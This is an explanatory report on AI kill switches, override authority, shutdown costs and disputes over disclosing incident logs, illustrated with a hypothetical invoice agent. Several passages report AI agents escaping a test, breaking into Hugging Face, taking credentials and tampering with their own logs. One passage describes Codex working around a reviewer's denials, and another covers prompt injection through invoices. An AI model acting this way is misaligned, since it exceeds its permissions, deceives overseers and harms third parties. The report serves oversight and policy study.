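Other attackers want to disable a stop mechanism. Refineries and chemical plants have safety systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous, and Feldgoise and colleagues cite these as an established form of kill switch. In 2017, attackers put malicious software, later named Triton, into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Investigators found it after the plant shut down unexpectedly. The controllers had a physical key that could block changes to their programs, but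 someone had left it in the position that allowed changes.

Insiders can misuse an override because they already have access to it or know someone who does. In 2010 a car dealer in Austin, Texas, had a system that could remotely disable the cars of customers who fell behind on their payments. More than 100 customers found that their cars would not start or that their horns would not stop. Wired reported that police had arrested a former employee. The dealer had closed that person's account after a layoff, but police said the employee had logged in with a colleague's account.

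An insider can also exploit a keep-alive signal. According to the US Department of Justice, a software developer at a company in Ohio wrote a program that would lock out other users if the company ever disabled the developer's own account. When the company did so in 2019, thousands of people lost access. The program worked like a keep-alive signal that depended on one employee keeping their job. Companies that use keep-alive signals should have a second person review every change to the conditions that keep the signal running.

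### Authentication, narrow scope and local control

The accounts software should accept a pause command only from someone who has proved their identity through a personal account rather than a shared password. Each command should carry a unique number and an expiry time, so that nobody can record a genuine command and reuse it.

But authentication can also lock out someone who should be able to use the override. A factory's emergency stop has no password because anyone close enough to press it has already passed through the gate. For the same reason, the invoice company could put a physical override button in the accounts office and require a login only from people elsewhere.

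The more harm a false stop would do, the more protection the stop control needs. If a needless pause in payments costs €500, the company can afford to let many people order one. Their permission should cover nothing else, so that someone who steals a clerk's login can pause payments but cannot resume them, read invoices or change a supplier's bank details.

A stop that halts every agent in the company deserves a two-person rule. The difficulty is that two people are harder to reach than one. Suppose each keyholder has a 1% chance of losing their key to a thief in a given year, and is unreachable 5% of the time:

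| Who must agree to a stop | Chance that thieves get enough keys in a year | Chance that too few keyholders answer in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| One named person | 1% | 5% |
| Any one of three people | 3% | 0.01% |
| Both of two people | 0.01% | 9.8% |
| Any two of three people | 0.03% | 0.7% |

Requiring any two of three people protects against both theft and absence better than relying on one person. For the ordinary pause, where speed matters more than avoiding a false alarm, letting any one of the three act is better still. These figures assume that thefts and absences are independent. If all three people keep their keys in the same password manager, one break-in may expose every key, and if all three attend the same conference, they may all be unreachable at once.

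The company running the agent also needs some control on its own premises. Axios reports that Salesforce's MuleSoft promises a kill order from its Agent Kill Switch will hold even if the agent tries to evade it. Operators want this when the order is genuine, but a forged order would be just as hard to evade. The company running the agent should therefore be able to start its fallback without the supplier's help, as the Ukrainian staff did at their substations. Restarting the agent should still take two people.

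### Nvidia's case against kill switches in chips

The argument about misuse is sharpest for controls built into chips, because a single design may run in data centres all over the world. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, over alleged security risks in a chip it sold there. In Washington, meanwhile, lawmakers had proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. On August 5, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published a blog post called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*

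Reber argued that a kill switch in a chip would be a permanent flaw that the chip's owner could not control, and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He compared it with the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted messages using a secret method and had a built-in way for officials to decode them. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could block the officials' access while still using the encryption, and the project failed. Reber did not object to software that lets people wipe a lost phone remotely, because the owner chooses to use it. He also warned that hardware kill switches would damage trust in American technology.

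The case for hardware controls is that they could still work when all other safeguards have failed, because every copy of a model needs chips. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed chips that would run only with valid authorisation. Another proposal that year, described in HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong*, would give each chip a co-processor holding a cryptographic certificate that a regulator would renew periodically. Without renewal, the chip would stop or slow down, according to Slashdot. The scientists who proposed the mechanism warned that criminals might try to exploit it.

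The two sides are partly discussing different designs. Reber's comparison with the Clipper chip is strongest against a secret mechanism, whereas a licensing scheme could be public and known to buyers. A public scheme would still have a single point of control, because whoever obtained the key that signs the licences could refuse to renew them, or could renew them for chips that a regulator wanted to stop. The 2024 proposal also included a rule that several parties must approve risky training runs, and the same rule could protect the signing key.

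Nvidia has a commercial interest in this dispute, because a chip that the US government could switch off would be hard to sell in China, but its security argument doesn't depend on that interest. A licence is also a slow way to stop a chip. If a regulator renews it every 30 days and then decides to stop the chip, the chip will keep running for 15 days on average. Shorter periods would stop chips sooner, but they would also let an attacker who blocked the renewals shut chips down sooner. Chip licences are therefore better suited to enforcing a lasting ban than to halting an agent in an emergency.

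Some of the aims do not require a stop mechanism. In December 2025 Nvidia described optional software that lets data centres monitor their chips, including their location, and said it contained no kill switch. A regulator worried about smuggling may need only the chips' location, but the software will not provide it if a smuggler doesn't install it.

### Who should hold the power to stop a model

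A government can misuse a kill switch without hacking into any system. In the Lawfare article *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue that lawmakers want AI kill switches but have left it dangerously unclear who triggers them, what they shut off and when using them is justified. The export controls that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026 show what can go wrong on each of these points.

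Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick triggered that stop by letter. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes the 24 hours before it. Security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to the Treasury Secretary. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, but Rasser also counts it as a competitor. No independent body published a check of the claim.

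The order named only foreign nationals but cut off every customer. One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on June 23 and told the court that losing access was eroding its viability. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, notes that the shutdown also hurt cybersecurity defenders. A narrower measure was possible. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the government let a limited set of vetted users regain access to one of the models on June 26, four days before it lifted the controls.

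*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both sides of the continuing dispute over whether the order was justified. David Sacks, the White House's former AI lead, said the flaw could make a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and that other public models could also find. The Pentagon was separately fighting Anthropic over military use of its models, and the Defense Secretary publicly celebrated the order. That does not prove the order was retaliation, but outsiders could not rule it out because the government published neither its evidence nor its legal basis.

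#### The supporters' reply

Supporters of a government stop power can answer that the events of June show the danger of improvising such a power, not of having one. In a statement published by Rep. Ted Lieu, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models. He wanted Congress to act before a crisis forced it to. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compared such controls to brakes, which let people drive fast, according to an article on Lieu's website.

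ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* points out that a developer who notices a dangerous fault in another company's system might need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to act. It also notes that a regulator might need to stop several companies' systems at once, which governments have no way to do now.

The AI Kill Switch Act would settle some of what was unclear in June. It names the official who decides, lists the incidents that allow an order, requires proportionate action and gives companies access to a court. But it sets no expiry date for orders and doesn't require anyone outside the government to confirm the evidence. Lawyers and technologists argue in *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that a mandatory switch would itself create new dangers for critical infrastructure, and that the law should focus on testing,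 secure design and resilience.

Rasser would give the power to an independent agency whose leaders serve fixed terms. When a serious threat appeared, the agency would have 72 hours to check the specific claim before it could issue a temporary order. It would then have to issue a written determination within 30 days, or the order would lapse. The government would carry the burden of proof. The remedy would match the problem, so a narrow flaw in a model's safeguards might require only a patch and monitoring.

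This would have suited the June dispute, which concerned a possible weakness in a product. It would be too slow for an agent already causing harm, since an agent that acts every ten seconds takes almost 26,000 actions in 72 hours. For such emergencies, a better rule would let the order take effect immediately and expire after 72 hours unless an independent reviewer had confirmed the evidence. A mistaken or malicious order could still do damage for up to three days.

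### Why a common connector widens exposure

Open protocols save work because one design connects many systems, but a flaw in that design can spread just as widely. In July 2025 the security company JFrog disclosed a critical flaw in mcp-remote, a program that connects AI applications to remote MCP servers and had been downloaded more than 437,000 times. Two months later Koi Security reported that an MCP connector for sending email had worked normally until its developer released an update that secretly copied users' messages to an outside address.

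Suppose the invoice company has 12 private connections, and each has a 5% chance of a serious flaw in a given year. On average, 0.6 of them will have one, and there is a 46% chance that at least one does. If all 12 used one shared design with the same 5% chance, the average would still be 0.6, but all 12 would be vulnerable at once in one year out of 20, and none would be in the other 19. The shared design lowers average exposure only if extra scrutiny makes a flaw less likely.

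Connectors for AI agents have a further weakness because a language model, unlike an ordinary program, may treat a sentence in an invoice as an instruction rather than data. If one agent can read outside email, open the accounts and reach the bank, a hostile message may affect all three. The company can reduce this danger by giving each connection its own credential, approving every new version of a connector before use, and making the pause setting inaccessible through the connector. The overseer's screen should have read-only access to the logs.

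#### Published designs and secret keys

Security engineers mostly oppose keeping a protocol's specification secret, even though publishing it lets anyone search it for flaws. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy obtained its design, provided the key stayed secret. A company can replace a stolen key in minutes, whereas replacing a design may take years.

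Police and emergency services in many countries use TETRA, a radio standard from the 1990s whose encryption methods were secret. In 2023 the Dutch firm Midnight Blue revealed that an eavesdropper could break one of these methods with ordinary computers. Outside experts might have found the weakness decades earlier if they had been able to study the methods. ETSI, the standards body responsible, later decided to publish them.

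Publishing a protocol lets outsiders examine it but doesn't guarantee that they will. The Heartbleed flaw stayed in OpenSSL, a widely used open-source security program, for about two years before researchers reported it in 2014. A company choosing an open protocol should therefore ask who has tested it and how quickly its maintainers fix reported faults. It should publish the format of its stop command but keep secret the keys, the list of people who hold them and the exact thresholds that trigger its fraud alerts.

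### The dispute over OpenAI's logs

Publishing a log format helps people interpret logs but doesn't determine who may read them. On August 10, 2026, Rep. Greg Casar (2026) and 28 other members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI to publish its logs of the July break-in at Hugging Face and to answer 23 questions by August 24. They said the incident might affect national security, and they wanted to know whether OpenAI had been negligent. In several questions, they asked for information available only in internal records, such as what instructions and scoring rules the models had received and how often OpenAI's agents had exceeded their permissions in the past year.

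OpenAI replied on August 31, according to Casar, although The Next Web dates the letter to September 2. It referred to a conference talk, its own blog post, the research by METR and Redwood Research, and technical reports by Hugging Face and the software company JFrog, but did not supply the logs. Neither Casar's answer nor The Next Web's article mentions a reason for withholding them.

Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and objected to OpenAI's reliance on the outside research. OpenAI had chosen the investigators and given them six days of supervised access. The investigators did not see everything the models had written and could examine only the period from June 26 to July 13. That left out the agents' use of message boards from May onwards and the reported compromise of OpenAI's own systems after July 13. The investigators used AI in their analysis and could not rule out errors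 in it. One person working six eight-hour days would have had just over two minutes to read each of the about 1,300 transcripts.

Casar used the outside research to argue that the incident was far larger than OpenAI's first disclosures suggested, and that agents had first crossed the company's internet boundary on May 26. He also said OpenAI had not stated how many times its models had reached the internet without permission, how it had classified their risk before the test, or what had happened to the credentials and data they took. The published reports described the task instructions and scoring rules without reproducing them.

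Anthropic received a similar request about its own security lapses and also kept its logs private. In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), Rep. Greg Casar complains that Anthropic left most of the questions at least partly unanswered, including how often its internal models had acted outside their authorised containers.

The House members could not compel answers because they belong to the minority party. Only the Speaker, Mike Johnson, could bring the companies' chiefs in to testify under oath (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). In September, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from the majority party, also opened an investigation and gave OpenAI until October 1 to answer 16 questions (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*).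 Hawley called it reckless that testing had continued after OpenAI detected the behaviour, and wrote that Americans "deserve to know the details" (Solender and Curi, 2026, *Scoop*).

### The evidence Anthropic redacted

In autumn 2026, Anthropic gave METR, an outside organization, unusually deep access to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but limited what METR could publish. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the result, and METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate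 other AI developers".

METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see roughly where the gaps are. They still cannot check the reasoning, which matters because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and another expert might have chosen a different one.

Leaving out detail can also change a conclusion. In August, Anthropic's public risk report said AI had sped up its research considerably, but by a factor of less than 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have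 been more informative.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but the public report drew attention to the number 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. People who read only the public version had little reason to suspect that the margin was so small.

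### The case for secrecy and the case for disclosure

Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions. If its methods do speed up AI research, a detailed account could help less careful developers do the same. A competitor could also use an agent's written reasoning to learn how a company trains its models, without paying for the research.

Users also have an interest in secrecy. The invoice agent's log contains suppliers' bank details and the names of clerks who made mistakes. A log of the July break-in might contain credentials the agents stole or data belonging to Hugging Face's customers, who never agreed to publication. It might also describe unfixed software flaws. The House members raised this danger indirectly when they asked whether OpenAI had told software makers about the vulnerabilities its models had found. Publishing the test's instructions and scoring rules could spoil the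 test for future models, and publishing the alert thresholds could help an agent or an intruder stay below them.

Most of these reasons justify withholding only particular passages of a log, and only for a time. A company can replace stolen passwords and wait for software makers to repair the flaws, then publish those passages. A trade secret may last longer, but a list of times when agents crossed a boundary reveals little about their training.

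The investigators argue for access because a company describing its own failure has a reason to understate it and also chooses what counts as relevant. In July OpenAI said its agents had broken into Hugging Face to obtain answers, but outside researchers who read the transcripts reached a different conclusion about the agents' purpose. If those researchers had not seen the transcripts, other laboratories might have prepared for the wrong problem. Members of Congress also need to know how often agents escape from tests before they can sensibly decide whether to exempt structured testing from the AI Kill Switch Act.

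Disclosure also helps people who have no dispute with the company. Hugging Face's customers need to know what the agents took, and anyone who runs similar software may be vulnerable in the same ways. The weakest part of the investigators' argument is the demand for full public release. Congress can establish when OpenAI received an alert without seeing Hugging Face's passwords, and it could first have asked to read the logs in confidence.

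### Ways to share part of the data

#### Tiered access

Tiered access gives each group of readers the part of a log it needs. The invoice company might publish the number of overrides each quarter. A supplier could see every action that affected its own invoices. An auditor could read all the records with codes in place of clerks' names, while a regulator investigating a fraud could obtain the names too.

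Under the EU's AI Act, authorities may demand the source code of a high-risk system only if they need it to assess whether the system complies, and only after testing and the provider's documents have proved insufficient. They must keep the code confidential.

People can sometimes be identified even when records use codes or totals instead of names. If only one clerk works on Sundays, colleagues can work out who "clerk 17" is from the time of an override. A company that alone decides who can read which records can also put every embarrassing one in the most restricted access tier, so a contract or law should set the tiers before an incident.

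#### Inspection on site

During an inspection, outsiders read the raw records on the company's own machines and take away only their notes. This protects customers' data and trade secrets well, because no copy leaves the building. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the government use on-site inspection to verify that a company had carried out a stop order.

The July investigation shows that this method can miss whatever lies outside the systems and dates inspectors are allowed to see. Inspectors should therefore be able to extend the period if the evidence leads outside it. They should also choose which transcripts to read in full, since a company could otherwise select harmless ones.

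A company can make later inspection of its logs more trustworthy without revealing their contents. Soon after an incident, it can give a regulator a digital fingerprint of the logs, a short string that would change if anyone altered even one character. An inspector who arrives months later can recalculate the fingerprint and compare the two. A match shows that nobody has edited the logs since the first fingerprint was calculated, but not that they were complete or accurate at that point. This limit matters when agents have tampered with their own records, as they did in July.

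#### Redaction checked by a third party

An outsider can read the complete document and report whether the deletions affect its conclusions. Anthropic and METR tried this in October 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage its work. A similar review followed in March 2026. METR then used the same method with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no further redactions mattered to METR's conclusions.

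That sentence is valuable because it lets readers judge a gap that would otherwise be unknown. But the public has to trust the reviewer, who depends on the company's goodwill for access to the next report. The check may also miss evidence that was never in the report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) describes a case in which Anthropic removed five passages from the public version and put some of its supporting evidence in a separate, unpublished document. Unlike a blacked-out passage, evidence kept in a separate document leaves no sign in the report that something is missing.

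The method would be stronger if a neutral arbitrator decided disputed redactions and if each redaction expired after a year unless the company showed that the reason for it still applied.

#### The EU Data Act

Since September 12, 2025, the EU's Data Act has given users of connected products, such as cars, tractors and factory machines, a right to the data these products generate. A manufacturer cannot refuse to share the data just by calling it a trade secret. In law, a trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and whose holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret.

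Suppose a warehouse operator wants a record of every time its staff overrode a robot, and the manufacturer says some fields reveal how its motors work. The manufacturer must identify those fields and agree on safeguards with the operator, such as a confidentiality agreement or strict limits on who may read them. If they cannot agree, or the operator breaks the agreement, the manufacturer may withhold or suspend that data. It may refuse outright only in exceptional cases, when it can show it would very probably suffer serious economic damage despite the safeguards. In each case the manufacturer must give its reasons in writing and notify the national authority, and the operator can challenge the decision. The operator may not use the data to develop a competing robot.

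This arrangement is the most balanced because the company that wants secrecy has to justify it field by field. However, the right covers data that the product collects but generally not what the manufacturer infers from them, so the warehouse might receive the robot's speed and position but not the risk score that made it stop. The right also doesn't cover an invoice agent that exists only as software, because that is not a connected product. The Act's separate rules on changing cloud providers may help the invoice company export its own data, but a provider can withhold data about its service's internal workings if releasing them would expose trade secrets and withholding them does not obstruct the move.

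#### The exemption in the American bill

By contrast, the AI Kill Switch Act would exempt non-public information that companies submit under it from federal freedom-of-information law and from state, local and tribal open-records laws. The bill makes no exception for information that has lost its commercial value or for summaries that omit the company's name.

The exemption has a sensible purpose, because companies may report more candidly if their reports do not become public. But aviation shows that candour does not require so much secrecy. NASA removes identifying details from pilots' confidential reports and publishes many of them, so other airlines can learn from a near miss without knowing whose it was. Under the bill, Congress would receive a report after each stop order, naming the company and the actions ordered, but an incident that led to no order might remain known only to the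 company and the department. Requiring an anonymous summary of each incident to be published within, say, six months would preserve most of the exemption's protection while providing much of the benefit of disclosure.

The methods differ in what they keep safe and in what outsiders lose:

| Method | What it protects | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Tiered access | Personal data, customers' records and technical secrets | The details behind the public totals |
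| Inspection on site | Raw logs, which never leave the company | Anything outside the agreed systems and dates |
| Redaction checked by a third party | Passages that would help rivals or attackers | The evidence for a conclusion, and any evidence the report left out |
| EU Data Act | Trade secrets, through safeguards agreed with the user | Inferred data and, in exceptional cases, whole fields |
| AI Kill Switch Act exemption | All non-public information that companies submit | Incident reports, from customers, researchers and the press |

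For an incident like the one in July, a company could combine several of these methods. It could give a regulator the logs' fingerprint within days, publish a timeline as soon as software makers had fixed the flaws, and let inspectors it had not chosen read the rest on its premises. Congress could read the instructions and scoring rules in confidence. None of this would require the company to publish a password or reveal its training methods to a rival.

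## What override and logging cost in speed and availability

Even when nobody misuses an override, people spend time approving actions, logs take up storage, and a stopped system does no work. A company that knows how much time and storage it uses, and how much work it loses, can decide which actions need approval, how much to log and when to stop the system.

### The hours that approval adds

In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who had to decide on all 18 of an agent's actions took an average of 142.1 seconds, or about 7.9 seconds per action. At that rate, approving every action in a 500-action task would take 66 minutes.

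A company can save most of this time by asking for approval only when an action is risky. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, does most of its work in a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can do little damage, and needs approval to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 720 (7.2%) needed approval. At that rate, a 500-action task would need 36 approvals, which would take a person less than five minutes.

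If people intervene only afterwards, the agent never waits. Someone still has to read what it did, which would take 17 minutes at an assumed two seconds per action. If one task in ten needs a two-hour repair, repairs add an average of 12 minutes per task.

An agent that asks for approval also waits for the person to notice the request. The last column of this table assumes that each request goes unseen for one minute:

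| Arrangement | Requests | Person's time | Delay to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every action | 500 | 1.1 hours | 9.4 hours |
| A person approves only risky actions | 36 | 0.1 hours | 0.7 hours |
| A person reviews the work afterwards | 0 | 0.5 hours, including repairs | None |

The first two arrangements will also need some repairs, since people approve many bad actions. Reviewing an action afterwards is no use if nobody can undo it, as with a payment to a fraudster.

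Real waits vary widely rather than lasting one minute each. SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington project that analyses coding-agent sessions, found that a tiny minority of very long gaps accounts for nearly all the time agents spend waiting for a user's next message. A request that arrives just after the user has left for an hour's lunch may delay the task more than the other 35 requests combined. Having a colleague who can answer while the user is away would therefore save more time than reading each request faster.

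Whether the delay matters depends on the job. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) examined 20 deployed agents in detail and found that only five had to respond in real time. The other 15 could take minutes, because the same work could take people days. The invoice agent can also take minutes, since few bills are due within the hour.

Approving a coding agent's tool run can take longer than the run itself. Daniel Vaughan's *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (2026), a summary of a large study of coding agents, gives a median of 166 milliseconds per tool run and a mean of 16.7 seconds. A 7.9-second approval takes about 48 times as long as the median run but about half as long as the mean, which is raised by a few very long runs.

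Time also measures only part of the burden. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Most (83%) said that agents had reduced their workload, yet 63% found at least half of the survey's ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding.

#### Rules and automatic checks

People can write rules in advance so that the agent makes fewer requests. In the 18-action experiment, these rules cut the number of requests by 39%, to an average of 10.9. But total time fell by only 9%, to 128.8 seconds, and the researchers did not consider this reduction reliable. Writing the rules probably took up most of the time saved. In a 500-action task, that writing time would be spread over many more actions.

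Software can also approve actions. In OpenAI's snapshot, a separate agent reviewed the 720 requests and denied seven. Codex found another way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask a person after the other three. At that rate, about one in seven 500-action tasks would stop for a person. But in tests with artificial cases, the reviewer missed about one in ten of the actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

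Automatic approval takes time as well. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Caper, which runs each command in a sandbox and shows the effects to a second model, which then allows or blocks the command. The median decision took 3.2 seconds, and the sandbox added about half a second to each command that Caper allowed. At those speeds, checking all 500 actions would take 31 minutes and checking 36 would take about two, so sorting actions by risk is worthwhile even when no person is involved.

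### What a log costs

If a large company's agents take ten million actions a day and each log entry takes up 4 kilobytes (KB), the event log grows by 40 gigabytes (GB) a day. It reaches about 7.3 terabytes (TB) in six months, the minimum retention period that the EU's AI Act will require for high-risk systems. If the company also keeps every full input and output, at 200 KB per action, those take up about another 366 TB over the same period.

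If ordinary cloud storage costs $23 per terabyte per month, storing six months of short entries costs about $170 a month, and storing six months of full records costs about $8,400 a month. The company could keep only the latest 30 days of full records there and move the rest to an archive. If the archive costs $4 per terabyte per month, the bill for full records falls to about $2,600 a month, though retrieving old records may take hours.

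Making a log searchable can cost more than storing it. If a log search service charges $0.50 per gigabyte it receives, the short entries cost $600 a month and the full records $30,000. The company could therefore send it only the short entries, each with a reference to the full record in storage.

Smaller companies pay much less for storage. If the invoice agent takes 20 actions for each of its 400 daily invoices, six months of full records come to about 290 GB, which costs less than $7 a month to store at the same price. Storage costs are therefore no reason for such a company to log less, though privacy may be. Yet only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited what their agents did.

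Logging can also slow a system down. The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 on iTeh Standards warns of this and tells designers to choose what to log according to risk. They might, for example, record inputs more often during a cyberattack.

Caper does far more than ordinary logging. It copies the state of the workspace and traces everything a command does, which added a measured half-second to each command, or about four minutes over 500 commands. The median raw trace was 62.5 KB, but the summary Caper gave its approving model was only 0.9 KB. An ordinary log entry takes much less time to write, and the software can usually write it while the agent keeps working. For payments, the software should finish writing the entry before it sends the money, because a crash could otherwise erase the record. If each entry takes an assumed ten milliseconds, logging would delay 500 payments by five seconds in total.

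A system may have to stop when its log is full. The draft standard requires the technical documentation to justify limits on storage and specify what the system does when the log's memory is overloaded. The invoice agent should pause, because nobody could trace payments it made without recording them. Software that warns nurses about sepsis should keep running and alert staff that it has stopped recording. Overwriting the oldest entries would let either system keep running, but might break the six-month rule.

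### When a stop is worth its cost

The earlier rule for pausing the invoice agent included the cost of a stop, C, only when the alarm was false. If the company pays C for every stop, stopping is worthwhile when pL > C, or p > C/L, where p is the chance that the incident is real and L is the loss a stop would prevent. The two rules give almost the same threshold when L is much larger than C.

If a stop costs $200,000 and would prevent a $20 million loss, it breaks even when the chance of that loss is 1%. At that chance, 100 stops would cost $20 million and prevent one incident on average, and 99 would be false alarms. At a 5% chance, 95 of the 100 stops would still be false alarms, but the company would avoid $100 million in losses for the same $20 million. A high share of false alarms therefore does not show that a company stops its systems too readily.

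This calculation assumes that staff keep responding. In an article about its automated code reviewer, OpenAI warns that people will bypass a safeguard that is "slow, noisy, or cumbersome". The company accepted slightly more missed faults in return for fewer false alarms.

A milder action can reduce the cost of false alarms. Suppose slowing the system down costs $20,000 and would prevent half of the $20 million loss. Slowing it down is worthwhile once p exceeds 0.2%. A full stop becomes the better choice only above 1.8%, where the extra $10 million it might save is worth more on average than the extra $180,000 it costs.

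Checking the alarm before stopping can also save money if harm builds up slowly. Suppose the chance of a real incident is 1% and a 30-minute check will show whether the incident is real. Checking first avoids a needless $200,000 stop 99% of the time, which saves $198,000 on average. If a real incident would do $2 million of damage in those 30 minutes, waiting costs $20,000 on average, so the company should check first. But the company should stop immediately if the incident would do the full $20 million of damage in that time, because the average cost of waiting rises to $200,000, more than the check saves.

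#### Where the rule fails

Often nobody knows the probability of an incident. If experts' estimates for a new kind of incident run from 0.1% to 10%, the company can't use a 1% threshold to decide whether to stop the system. It can instead compare the cost of a needless stop, $200,000, with the cost of a missed incident, $20 million, which favours stopping. But if it reasoned this way about every vague worry, the system would stay off permanently, so it should do so only when there is a specific warning sign, such as an agent using a credential that nobody gave it.

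The rule does not account for irreversible harm. It treats one $20 million loss as equal to a hundred losses of $200,000, but a company with $10 million in reserves would survive many of the small losses and go bankrupt from the large one. The company should therefore stop the system at a lower probability of a large loss than the rule suggests. When people may die, putting a price on the loss hides a moral judgement that the company should make openly.

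The stop itself may endanger people. If it carries a 0.5% chance of an accident costing $20 million, its average cost rises by $100,000 and the threshold rises from 1% to 1.5%. The stop may also endanger different people from those it protects. The problem is greatest for very broad stops. In a 2025 paper for RAND, Vermeer concluded that shutting down the internet to contain a rogue AI would severely disrupt essential services and probably not work fully.

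### Why companies hesitate to stop

A company may have a working stop mechanism and a sensible threshold for using it, yet keep the system running because stopping it would hurt the company's operations and competitive position, as Vermeer described to Hall.

Suppose, under the stopping rule, that the company would bear only $2 million of the $20 million loss, and its customers and strangers the rest. The chance of a real incident at which stopping pays off for the company then rises from 1% to 10%. If customers who leave during the stop would take another $300,000 of business with them, the cost of stopping rises to $500,000 and the threshold to 25%. Most of that business would go to competitors, so society would lose little. With a 5% chance of a real incident, the company would protect its profits by doing nothing, even though a stop would prevent far more harm than it caused.

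A manager who stops an AI system whenever there is a 5% chance that something is wrong will stop it unnecessarily 19 times out of 20, and each time the company can see exactly how much money it lost. A manager who lets the system run will usually seem to have been right. Companies should therefore judge these decisions by what the manager knew at the time.

If lawmakers made the company liable for the whole $20 million, its threshold would fall from 25% to 2.5%. Concern for its reputation can also lower the threshold, which may be one reason OpenAI paused some of its training after the July incident.

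### Planning for a supplier's shutdown

Deployers can also lose a system they want to keep running. In June, a government order cut off Anthropic's customers from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 19 days. That is about 5% of a year, while a supplier that promises 99.9% availability allows for less than nine hours of downtime a year. According to McCann, Anthropic restored its own services first, and customers who used the models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait longer. A deployer that buys the same model through two companies therefore still depends on a single supplier.

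Such interruptions may become more common if Congress passes laws that create new powers to stop AI systems. Besides the AI Kill Switch Act, McEachran lists the AI Emergency Button Act, which Republican Tom Kean Jr. introduced in the House on September 24.

#### Contract terms

Contracts offer only limited protection. Bain & Company's *Resilience by Design* (2026) points out that no contract protects a customer against a government order. NetSPI's *When Your AI Provider Goes Bankrupt* says that promises of continued service often cannot be enforced in bankruptcy court.

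A contract is more useful for things the supplier can control. It can require the supplier to give notice before retiring a model and to regularly export the customer's settings and logs. Nikki Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, said in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that some companies already ask suppliers for a way to stop AI built into their products. Bhargava advised them to decide when, how and at what level to stop the AI, so that they don't cripple a technology they have paid for.

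#### A second supplier

After the June suspension, Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security suggested that companies might combine the newest models with older ones and downloadable ones, according to IT Brew's *Should companies plan to switch AI models?*. Joanna Chen, head of security at the password manager Dashlane, recommended building systems that let staff swap one model for another. A downloaded model would keep working through a supplier's outage, but it may be less capable.

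Open formats make switching AI suppliers easier, but many companies still find it hard. Bain & Company cite a 2026 Zapier survey of more than 500 US executives, in which 74% said that losing their main AI supplier would disrupt operations. Among those who had tried to switch, 58% said the move had failed or taken far more effort than expected. Zapier sells software that connects different companies' products and Bain sells advice, so both benefit from such worries. The figures are still a good reason to test a fallback before relying on it.

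Testing also affects whether a second supplier is worth paying for. Suppose keeping one ready would cost the invoice company €12,000 a year, and a 19-day outage would cost it €5,000 a day, or €95,000 in total. If the fallback always works, it is worth the money when the yearly chance of such an outage exceeds about 13%. In the survey, 42% of moves went reasonably well. If an untested fallback works only that often, the chance of an outage would have to exceed 30%.

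#### Manual procedures

People can keep essential work going if both suppliers fail, but probably not all of it. The invoice company would need eight clerks to match its agent for 19 days, so its plan should list places to find temporary staff. Clerks also need their own access to the accounts software and the bank, and regular practice so they remember how to pay an invoice without the agent.

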